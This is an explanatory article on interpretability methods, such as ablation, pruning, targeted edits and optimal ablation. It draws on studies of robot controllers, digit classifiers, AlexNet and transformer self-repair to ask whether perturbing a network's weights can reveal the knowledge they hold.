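# Can the Knowledge Stored in a Neural Network's Weights Be Read Out by Perturbing the Network?

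## What does it mean to say that knowledge is implicit in a network's weights?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that works almost entirely by multiplying and adding numbers. Some of these numbers come from outside the network, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The rest are the network's weights (or parameters). Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when someone uses the network. Whatever the network has learned must be in the weights somehow, because training changed nothing else. But the file that holds them is only a very long list of numbers, with no facts or rules written out.

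The knowledge in a network's weights is implicit because it shapes what the network does, though nobody wrote it into the network as a statement. One way to investigate it is structural perturbation, which means changing the network's weights, units or connections, but not its input, and observing the result, much as a mechanic might pull a fuse to see which lights go out. Whether perturbations can reveal the knowledge in a form people understand depends partly on how the network stores it and partly on what we count as knowledge.

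### Neurons, layers and language models

The smallest unit of a neural network is the neuron, an arithmetic operation named after the biological cell. A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight and adds up the products and one further number, called its bias. It then applies a simple function to the total. One common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a neuron using this function has weights of 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 1, inputs of 3 and 1 give a total of 0.5, which is its output. Inputs of 3 and 2 give a total of −1.5, so it outputs 0. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the weights as setting how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits another, and the biases as shifting the threshold at which each neuron responds.

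A layer is a group of neurons that receive the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights of a layer form a grid called the weight matrix, with one row for each neuron. The neurons' outputs for a particular input are called activations. A new input produces new activations but does not change the weights.

Training usually starts from random weights. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures the output's error as a single number. The training program then uses calculus to work out whether a small increase or a small decrease in each weight would lower the loss. It changes every weight slightly in the direction that does and goes on to the next example.

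For a large language model, the training examples are text. The model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that, after "The study found that", gives "participants" a probability of 8%, "women" 6%, and thousands of other tokens lower probabilities. If the text continues with "participants", the loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of 0.08, about 2.5. Training adjusts the weights slightly to raise this probability. At 50%, the loss would be about 0.7.

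Most language models are transformers. Inside a transformer, each token begins as a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token out of context. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds to it without erasing what was there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A block has two parts. The first contains several attention heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones and copy information from those that score as relevant. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, this is how "bank" comes to mean a riverbank when "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby. The second part is a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. One weight matrix expands the vector, a non-linear step follows, and another matrix returns the vector to its original size. According to Barolo, feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a model's weights,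 and models have from 12 to more than 100 blocks. After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector into scores for the next token.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a released model with 31,749,975,232 weights, nearly 30 billion of them in specialised feed-forward sub-networks. Reading all the weights at one per second, without stopping, would take about a thousand years.

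### A store without addresses

Patience would not help much anyway. In an ordinary computer, as Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, point out, separate components store data, hold instructions and do the processing, and an engineer can find the exact physical place where a given bit sits. They call information of that kind explicit. In a network the same weights do all these jobs at once, and nobody can say in advance how the information spreads across the neurons. (Their own way in was to remove groups of neurons from a trained robot controller.)

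One fact may depend on a great many weights, because every training example adjusts all of them together, and one neuron may serve many purposes. Inside a network, a feature such as "furriness" or "the Golden Gate Bridge" seems to correspond to a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons. A layer can hold more of these directions than it has neurons if they overlap a little, which is called superposition. Beckmann and Queloz describe superposition as a useful working hypothesis that may turn out to be wrong. The overlap causes interference: when one feature is active, those that overlap with it become slightly active too. Superposition also means that someone inspecting a single neuron may see traces of dozens of unrelated features.

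A neural network need not store knowledge this way. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) compares a transformer trained in the usual way with models whose contents a human or machine author wrote line by line. In one of these models, each unit of memory is a concept or a pair of concepts and has a direct address, as in a computer. The trained transformer has dense, overlapping keys (the patterns that call up its memories), which training set jointly. The lack of addresses is therefore a product of training. Anyone with the file can read the exact value of every weight, but has no index for finding a particular memory among them.

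### Three grades of knowing a rule

The philosopher Martin Davies (1990) distinguished three grades of knowing a rule, which Budding (2025) applies to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* The strongest is explicit representation, as when a question-answering program stores the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and answers by looking it up. The weakest is mere conformity, which requires only that the system's behaviour agree with the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats from dogs may conform equally well to "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", if its answers so far fit both. Tacit knowledge lies between these two grades. The system contains no statement of the rule, but it has a structure, which Davies called a causal common factor, that produces all the behaviour the rule describes.

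Budding's example is a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". It answers correctly whether the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is located in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". The network might process every prompt about the tower through one shared mechanism, or it might have memorised each prompt and its answer separately. The answers are the same either way, but the effects of an intervention differ. Changing the shared mechanism alters every answer about the Eiffel Tower and no answers about the Brandenburg Gate, whereas changing one memorised pair alters only one answer. This difference is the basic argument for perturbing networks. It also answers an old objection from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how anyone could pick the rule that really guides a speaker out of the many that fit the speaker's behaviour equally well.

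The middle grade suits networks because the other two clearly do not. Explicit representation requires a sentence in the weights, and there is none. Conformity does not depend on what happens inside, so it cannot distinguish a network that has grasped a pattern from a very large table of answers. Davies doubted that networks reach even the middle grade. The objection is that "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" produce different patterns of activation, so the two inputs have no common property that could send them both into the same mechanism. Budding replies that they need not share an identical property. Language models turn inputs with similar meanings into nearby vectors, and nearness may be enough to send them into the same mechanism. As evidence, when researchers edited one fact in a model, the change often, though not always, carried over to paraphrases. Budding calls the case preliminary.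 Nearness comes in degrees, so tacit knowledge seems to be a matter of degree as well. For example, a network might have a mechanism that most questions about the Eiffel Tower share and a few bypass. Budding also allows that the mechanism could extend over several layers that partly duplicate one another. Some philosophers would not call this kind of state "knowledge" at all, since it may involve no concepts or beliefs. That dispute can wait, because experiments can test only the claim about causes.

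### Eliciting, localising and reading out

A researcher might elicit, localise or read out the knowledge implicit in a network's weights, and people often confuse these three aims. Eliciting knowledge means getting the network to act on it or reveal it. Localising it means finding which parts of the network it depends on. Reading it out means producing a statement that a person can understand and that correctly describes what the network has learned.

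Someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France and gets "Paris" has elicited something, but the answer doesn't show where in the weights it came from, or whether the model holds a general fact about France or one memorised string of words. It is also possible to localise knowledge without eliciting it. An engineer who retrains a single layer and freezes all the others can be sure that whatever the model gained depends on that layer, without asking the model any questions or knowing what it gained. And a person can sometimes read out what a network does without testing it or searching for a location. Anyone who knows a little matrix arithmetic can see that a layer whose four weights are 2, 0, 0 and 2 doubles its input.

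A read-out can also predict a network's outputs correctly but misdescribe how it computes them, as the rule about pointy ears would if the network actually responds to pupils. An explanation that matches how the network computes is called faithful. Faithfulness is harder to check than accuracy. Researchers can often train a small classifier to decode information from a model's activations, such as the positions of pieces on a game board or the latitude of a city, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this does not show that the model uses the information. The same survey describes better evidence from a model that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its behaviour changed when researchers interfered with that representation.

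Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 test by Adly Templeton and colleagues on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The team had found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This was not a structural perturbation, because it changed activations and not weights, but the logic is the same. The two kinds of intervention are also connected, because a feature becomes visible in the activations only when the weights and biases make certain neurons respond to certain inputs.

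Perturbations of the network itself come in six main forms.

- Ablation removes or neutralises a part, such as a neuron or a piece of a weight matrix, often by setting its numbers to zero.
- Pruning strips out the many weights or units that seem to matter least and keeps the smaller network that remains.
- Noise injection adds random numbers to the weights.
- A targeted edit changes the weights by a calculated amount, in the hope of altering one association and sparing the others.
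- Decomposition rewrites the weights as a sum of simpler pieces, which a researcher can then switch off one by one.
- An infinitesimal change is so small that calculus can give its effect on the output, with no need to try it out.

### A memory made of four weights

How much the choice among these matters is easiest to see in a case small enough to work by hand. It relies on an old idea, the associative memory, in which a key calls up a value. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) uses the example of Paris as the key and the Eiffel Tower as the value. On its account a transformer has two such memories: the attention layers keep a short-term one, which the model discards when it finishes with a text, and the feed-forward layers keep a lasting one in their weights. Teuvo Kohonen had already described a memory in the form of a single matrix in 1972, as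 *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) recounts. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) writes it like this:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a key, each $v_j$ is a value, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between them. The product $v_j u_i^{\top}$ is a matrix containing every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key. It has rank one, meaning that it responds to only one direction in its input and produces output along only one direction. The same paper proves, in a simplified setting, that training by gradient descent leads to a matrix of roughly this form.

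Now take the layer with the weights 2, 0, 0 and 2, and suppose that training taught it two associations. The key (1, 1) should give (2, 2), and the key (1, −1) should give (2, −2). It does both, and the matrix is the sum of one rank-one piece for each:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

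The obvious experiment is to ablate a neuron, which here means setting the first row of W to zero. The key (1, 1) then gives (0, 2) and the key (1, −1) gives (0, −2), so each association loses half its output and neither is removed. A researcher who knew only this result might correctly report that the first neuron contributes equally to both associations, but would not know how to separate them. Subtracting the first rank-one piece from the original W removes one association and leaves the other intact, since (1, 1) now gives (0, 0) and (1, −1) still gives exactly (2, −2). The associations are separable, but along directions that involve both neurons.

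But the same four weights also send (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 2), and those may be the pairs the network was trained on.

| Key | Original W | First row set to zero | First rank-one piece subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −2) | (2, −2) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |

If the lower two rows are the real memories, the verdict on the two experiments turns round. Zeroing the row now removes one association cleanly and spares the other, while the clever subtraction spoils both. Nothing in W says which pairs are the real ones. Nor is this a quirk of a very tidy matrix. Choose any full set of keys at right angles to one another, each of length one, and any weight matrix at all equals the sum of the rank-one pieces that link those keys to whatever the matrix returns for them. So "it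 doubles whatever comes in" is a complete account of what this layer computes, and it still leaves open what the layer learned. (Whole networks raise a similar difficulty, where rival explanations can fit the same weights.)

Recall is usually less clean in real layers. *Birth of a Transformer* notes that the input to a weight matrix is often a sum of several keys at once. The number of keys is also a problem. Clean recall needs keys at right angles to one another, and a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* of them, as *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) explains. Beyond that number, a key also retrieves parts of other values. The four-weight memory is already full, so adding a third association, from (1, 0) to (2, 1), disrupts the first two. Changing the lower left weight from 0 to 1 stores the new pair, but then (1, 1) gives (2, 3) instead of (2, 2),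 and (1, −1) gives (2, −1) instead of (2, −2). A memory that tolerates small errors can hold many more than *d* pairs, but each recalled value is slightly distorted by the other pairs.

Knowing which keys reach the layer when the network runs would settle the matter. Methods for editing facts in language models depend on this information. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) treats a feed-forward weight matrix as a Kohonen-style associative memory and calculates the change that stores a batch of new associations with the least total error across old and new ones. Besides the existing matrix and the new associations, the formula uses statistics on the keys already in use, which cannot be computed from the weight matrix alone.

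## What did removing groups of neurons reveal in a trained robot controller?

In 2018, Lillian and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University tried ablation, the removal of groups of neurons, on neural networks that steered a robot. They hoped to find "the implicit knowledge locked away in the network's weights". The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers have destroyed small areas of brain tissue for about two hundred years to learn what it does.

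### Lesions in brains and networks

Neuroscientists call this kind of damage a lesion. They reason, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes, that if damaging a region makes an animal worse at something, the region presumably helps produce that behaviour. A single lesion is weak evidence, though, because an injured animal may do worse at everything. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes a more elaborate design called a double dissociation. For example, damage to one region might impair memory but not movement, while damage to another does the reverse.

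Lesions and injuries have shown that parts of the brain specialise. In the motor cortex, for example, a separate patch of tissue controls each part of the body. Brains can also survive a lot of damage. Lillian and colleagues mention Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived a metal rod 3.2 centimetres thick passing through his left frontal lobe and later worked as a stagecoach driver. They wanted to know whether trained networks specialise and resist damage in the same way. Networks are much easier to study than brains because the experimenter can restore exactly what each cut removed.

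### The wire-loop task

The robot had to guide a metal loop along a curving wire without letting the two touch, as in the fairground game. The team trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a network proposes an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its weights to earn more reward. The network lost one point for each movement that made no progress. Even so, in the team's earlier work the network had rarely learned to go straight ahead when the wire was straight, and its movements were inaccurate and variable.

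The controller received an image. Three convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights across the image, reduced it to a smaller set of numbers. These passed through layers of 400 and 200 neurons to three outputs, which set how far the robot moved forward (up to 3 cm), how far it moved left or right (up to 3 cm), and how far it rotated (up to 90° either way).

Lillian and colleagues divided the second-to-last layer into 10 groups of neurons. If this was the layer of 200 neurons, as their description suggests, each group had 20. They silenced one group at a time by setting all its weights and biases to zero, and restored it before silencing the next. Each time, they recorded the network's outputs for the same 24 images, eight for each of three types of wire. The forward output hardly varied, so they kept only the sideways and rotational outputs. Each ablation gave 8 × 3 × 2 = 48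 numbers to compare with the intact network's. They reasoned that if a group helped the robot turn left, silencing it should change the outputs for wires that turn left.

The experiment used five networks, each trained from scratch until it could navigate a wire. This gave 50 ablations, each a point in a 48-dimensional space.

### Six clusters

Two points lie close together in this space if the two ablations changed the outputs in similar ways. After normalising each network's results, the team sorted the points with a standard algorithm, K-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats. The user has to choose the number of clusters. Lillian and colleagues tried every number from 2 to 12 and compared the results by their silhouette scores. The silhouette of one point is

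$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where *a* is its average distance from the other points in its own cluster and *b* is its average distance from the points in the nearest other cluster. It ranges from −1 to 1. A point with an average distance of 7 from its own cluster and 10 from the next scores 0.3. Six clusters gave the best average, 0.309, well clear of the scores for other numbers.

Every cluster included groups from at least four of the five networks, and half of the clusters included groups from all five. Silencing a group shifted the outputs in one direction whatever the image showed, though only a few groups had a large effect. Silencing groups in two of the six clusters shifted the proposed movement strongly to the right, which implies that these neurons normally push the robot left. No single ablation completely destroyed a network's ability to perform an action. Lillian and colleagues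 concluded that the networks had "clear localization of function", like the human brain, and some of the brain's resistance to damage. They also concluded that each new network had developed regions that did the same jobs as regions in the others.

### How strong is the evidence?

By a common rule of thumb, an average silhouette score above 0.7 indicates strong clusters, above 0.5 reasonable ones and above 0.25 weak ones. A score of 0.309 is near the bottom of the weak range. High scores are hard to reach in 48 dimensions, and six clusters stood out from the other numbers, which is some evidence for the grouping. But K-means divides any set of points into as many clusters as the user requests, and this set had only 50.

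The clusters' spread across the five networks is roughly what chance would produce. Fifty points in six clusters average about eight per cluster, and eight of the 50 points drawn at random would come from at least four networks about 90% of the time and from all five about 39% of the time. So the results from different networks overlap, but this doesn't show that each network contains a counterpart of the same six parts.

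Simple arithmetic may explain much of the consistency in direction. The neurons in this layer never output a negative number, and each one acts on the sideways output through a fixed weight, so a neuron with a positive weight can only push the robot left or do nothing. A group of 20 contains both neurons that push left and neurons that push right, and often one direction will outweigh the other for every image. A group that pushed left only when the wire turned left would have been more interesting. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes mean ablation, which replaces a part's output with its average over many inputs instead of zero. Here it would have left each group's constant push in place and shown only the effect that depends on the wire.

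The networks withstood damage because the team trained them with dropout, which silences neurons at random during training, in this case about a fifth of them at a time. Losing a tenth of one layer was a milder disruption than the dropout used throughout training.

Lillian and colleagues acknowledged that their grouping might be arbitrary and called for studies at other scales. They expected neighbouring neurons to do similar work because convolutional layers preserve the layout of an image. But the layer they removed neurons from was fully connected and had no such layout. Each of its neurons receives every output of the previous layer, so shuffling the neurons along with their weights would not change the network's behaviour. The ten groups were in effect random samples of the layer, and the paper reports no test of whether a different random division would give the same six types.

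Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) later made this kind of comparison in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They grouped the neurons of image classifiers by the strength of their connections or by how similarly they responded, then compared the damage from silencing each group with the damage from silencing each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. The non-random groups were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but they were not always more important on average.

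Even if the six types had passed every such test, the result would still be a set of rough labels, such as "pushes left". We could not tell from these labels what in the image makes the network turn, or how sharply it turns for a given bend. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had already shown how misleading such labels can be. They simulated the chip from an early games console and removed its transistors one at a time to see whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some removals stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading" as evidence of a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. They considered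 locating a function only the very beginning of understanding it.

### Smaller cuts

In the Aachen group's next study, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and silenced the 20 neurons in its first hidden layer one at a time. The intact network was right 94.6% of the time. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, mostly because the network could no longer recognise 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another lowered it by 11.6 points, and recognition of 1s fell far more than that of any other digit. Removing any one of four neurons hardly changed accuracy. Removing one neuron even improved the recognition of 5s by 5.7 points, although overall accuracy fell by 25.4 points.

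These results are clearer than the robot's because the experimenters knew which digit each image showed and could see which digits the network could no longer recognize. Meyes and colleagues also found that they could estimate a neuron's importance from its weights alone. The more its incoming weights had changed from their random starting distribution, the more its removal usually reduced accuracy, and the trend held on average across 20 further networks. This shows where training changed the network, but not what those changes encode.

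Even the ranking of neurons was less reliable than it seemed, partly because one neuron can cover for the loss of another. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, had already questioned the use of single lesions, even in simple neural systems. In a further study of image classifiers, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) concluded that the effect of removing a neuron is not enough by itself to show its importance.

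### Pruning until a person can write the rules

Older work did extract written rules from networks, by pruning them until very little remained. Gorban gives the two assumptions behind this approach in *Neuroinformatics*: a trained network usually has far more connections than its problem needs, and a person can read a sufficiently pruned network as an explicit procedure. *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data*, by Gorban, Mirkes and Tsaregorodtsev (1999), describes the method in three stages.

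The first stage is to train a network that solves the problem. The second is to simplify it, one small change at a time. The program may delete an input, a neuron or a connection, or it may round a weight to a simple value such as 1 or −1. To choose, it estimates how much each change would harm the network. Mirkes (2020), in *Artificial Neural Network Pruning to Extract Knowledge*, gives the estimate for changing a weight from *w* to *v*, on one training example with loss *L*:

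$$\chi = \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,(v - w) \right|$$

The fraction is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. If this rate is 0.1 and the weight is 0.8, rounding the weight to 1 should change the loss by about 0.02, and deleting it (setting it to 0) by about 0.08. The program averages such estimates over the training examples and over several rounds of training, makes the least harmful change and retrains the network. If the network can no longer solve the problem, the program restores the last version that could.

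Some changes serve only to make the network readable. The program can limit how many inputs each neuron has and replace a neuron's smooth response with a threshold, so that the neuron is either on or off. According to Mirkes, a neuron with one input is easy to interpret and one with two can usually be interpreted, but with three the interpretation is "not so clear".

In the last stage, a person writes the rules. The inputs already have meanings, so the person can work out what each first-layer neuron stands for, name it, and use those names to interpret the next layer.

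Gorban and colleagues describe a network that predicted whether the party in power would win a US presidential election. It learned from the elections of 1860 to 1980, each described by the answers to 12 yes-or-no questions. Pruning left five questions and two neurons. Strong economic growth and major political changes by the president favoured the party in power, whereas serious competition in its primaries and social tension counted against it. To see how such a network yields a rule, imagine a neuron (not one from the paper) with a weight of 1 for growth, −1 for primary competition and −1 for social tension, where "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0. If it switches on only when the total is above zero, its rule is "there was strong growth, no serious primary contest and no social tension". Five yes-or-no questions have only 32 possible combinations of answers, so a person can check the rules against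 every one.

This is a full read-out of the pruned network, but after so many deletions and rounds of retraining, that network may not work as the original did. Gorban and colleagues found that networks with the same initial design often ended up with different rules. In the election example, four questions remained every time but the fifth varied. They did not regard this as a fault, since a person can compare the competing rules and combine them. Mirkes adds that cases where the rules disagree show where more data would be useful. Both points are more helpful to someone studying elections than to someone who wants to know what one particular network has learned.

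The method also requires a small network. A neuron in the robot controller's 200-neuron layer has 400 inputs rather than two or three, and even 20 yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million combinations. Naming the neurons layer by layer requires inputs that each mean something, as the election questions do, but a single pixel or a single number in a word's vector means almost nothing. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019) point out in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* that networks that carry information from one step of a sequence to the next are harder still.

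Gorban and colleagues could retrain after every change because their networks trained in minutes. That would be impractical for a language model with 32 billion weights, and even removing 999 of every 1,000 weights would leave 32 million to interpret. The model may also have no short set of rules to find. The election network could shrink to two neurons because a short rule fits 31 elections. The capitals of the world's countries follow no such rule, so a network that has learned them all cannot shrink nearly as far without losing some.

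## Why can removing parts give the wrong picture?

Removing a part can make it seem less important or more important than it is. A network may do just as well without a part that was helping, because the part has a duplicate or because later layers make up for its loss. When removal does cause damage, some of it comes from whatever the experimenter puts in the part's place. A part can also carry information that the network never uses.

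### Duplicates

Suppose that either of two neurons is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing just one changes nothing, because the other still produces it. An experimenter who silences one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would end the behaviour.

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how damage affects the accuracy of image classifiers. They took AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and set a random share of the weights in one layer to zero. The intact network's top five guesses included the right category for 79.1% of images. Removing half the weights in any one of its three highest convolutional layers left this accuracy at 70.8% or higher. Removing up to 80% of the weights in either of two fully connected layers, which had been trained with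 dropout, lowered performance by less than 5%. Yet the network needed each of these layers, since removing all the weights in any one reduces its accuracy to chance. Removing half the weights in the first convolutional layer did far more damage, lowering accuracy to 26.9%.

Removing whole filters (a convolutional layer's small grids of weights) nearly always did more harm than removing the same number of weights scattered across the layer. Cheney and colleagues suggest that a filter with some weights missing still detects part of its pattern, whereas deleting the filter loses the whole pattern. An experimenter who deleted one weight at a time could probably test most of AlexNet without finding a weight that mattered.

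In a language model, a duplicate may do little until another part fails. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. The model must finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", and three heads, known as name movers, help copy that name to the output. The model's raw score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing them individually.

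Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part in every measurement that tests one part at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking put a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model alone. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The method requires someone to already know which parts to remove first. The test is also slightly circular, since researchers had originally found the eight backups by removing the name movers.

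### Later layers that make up the loss

Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the same running total, so a researcher can calculate a layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the chosen token. Removing the layer should lower the score by at least that much, and by more if later layers relied on its output.

Removing a part often lowers the score of the model's answer by less than the part contributed, because other parts compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more after attention layer 18 was removed. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored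 about 70% of the lost score. The model had trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause of this compensation.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from models running on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was partial and very uneven. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the lost direct effect on another, so removing the head improved the prediction.

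Part of the effect arises because the model divides the running total by a measure of its size before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Another part of the apparent repair comes from erasure. Imagine a head that adds 1 to the score of the right answer and a later neuron that subtracts 0.7 of whatever the head added, leaving 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The neuron works the same way as before, but the small drop makes it look as if the network has repaired most of the damage.

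Two papers from 2026 suggest that this kind of cancelling goes on all the time. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the one before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions and −1 opposite ones. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would almost never reach even −0.1. The pattern was missing early in training and grew stronger as training went on. When the team doubled or shrank a layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition rose or fell roughly in proportion. But GPT-2 did not show the pattern, and researchers first noticed backup heads in GPT-2 small, so correction between neighbouring layers cannot explain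 every case of self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair is nothing but the release of an opposition that was there from the start. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal. Instead of deleting these main neurons, the team moved them along a scale, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value for the statement. At λ = −1 it has its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. At each setting they measured how much some later part of the network contributed to the right verdict, and the results fell close to a straight line:

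$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *a* is what the part contributes when the main neurons give no signal, and γ is the slope of its response to that signal. Of the 81 later parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning that they work against the main neurons when the network runs normally. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight.

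The formula shows how a backup could seem to switch on while following the same rule throughout. A part with *a* = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 2 − 2 = 0 in the intact network, where λ = 1, so removing it does nothing. When the main signal is gone, λ = 0 and the part contributes 2, only because its input has changed.

This account explains more than the earlier ones, and it also predicts the slope from the weights alone. The more closely a main neuron's output weights lined up with the later part's input weights, the larger the slope tended to be (rank correlations were 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models). Still, the team had chosen parts whose outputs favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights among them may not be typical. The straight line also levels off beyond λ = −1. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the task with names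 followed the rule.

Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so an incomplete repair seldom hides them. But self-repair makes the size of the drop a poor measure of how much a part was contributing.

### What goes in the gap

Removing a part of a network means replacing its output with another number, because the next layer still requires an input from it. Setting the part's weights and biases to zero makes its output zero. Many experimenters leave the weights alone and overwrite the output with zero, the part's average output (mean ablation) or its output on some other input (resample ablation).

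These can give very different answers. Imagine a part that outputs 9 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 11 when it is plural, with a later layer that treats anything above 10 as plural. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, the average output of 10 is at λ = 0 and removes the signal. An output taken from another sentence is at 1 or −1, so it either changes nothing or reverses the signal. An output of zero is at −10 for plural subjects and +10 for singular ones. Either way, instead of removing the signal, it gives the later layer a signal for a singular subject that is ten times as strong as any real sentence could produce.

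Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of what the part conveyed about the input, from spoofing, the harm that a misleading replacement does. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the part's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x;a),\, M(x)\big)$$

*M(x)* is the intact model's output on input *x*, *M(x; a)* is its output with the part fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference between them. The program finds the constant *a* by adjusting it gradually, much as training adjusts a network's weights. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average damage is at least that of the best constant in the mixture.

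Li and Janson tested the best constant on the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, again using the task with names. For the median part, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the average. So most of the damage measured by the three usual methods came from spoofing. However, the best constant depends on the task and may still spoof later layers a little. Like the other methods, it also gives a part with a perfect duplicate an importance of zero.

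The choice also affects which parts end up in an explanation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zeroing was so disruptive that the researchers had to keep more parts than they did with averages to maintain good performance. Rushing and Nanda found cases where the right answer's score rose when they zeroed a head that was helping, only because the running total became smaller.

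Even if every activation copied into a network came from a real input, the combination may be one that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose that two neurons' activations, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's 1 with the second neuron's 1 gives (1, 1), which no input produces because it is about 1.41 from the origin.

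Some departures from the natural range of activations are harmless because the next layer's weights cancel them. Others activate a pathway that the network does not normally use, and that pathway may produce the answer the experimenter's hypothesis predicted. Grant and colleagues built small examples of this and found that three widely used methods of intervention all pushed activations outside their natural range. That alone does not prove that conclusions based on those methods are wrong.

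### Information that the network carries but does not use

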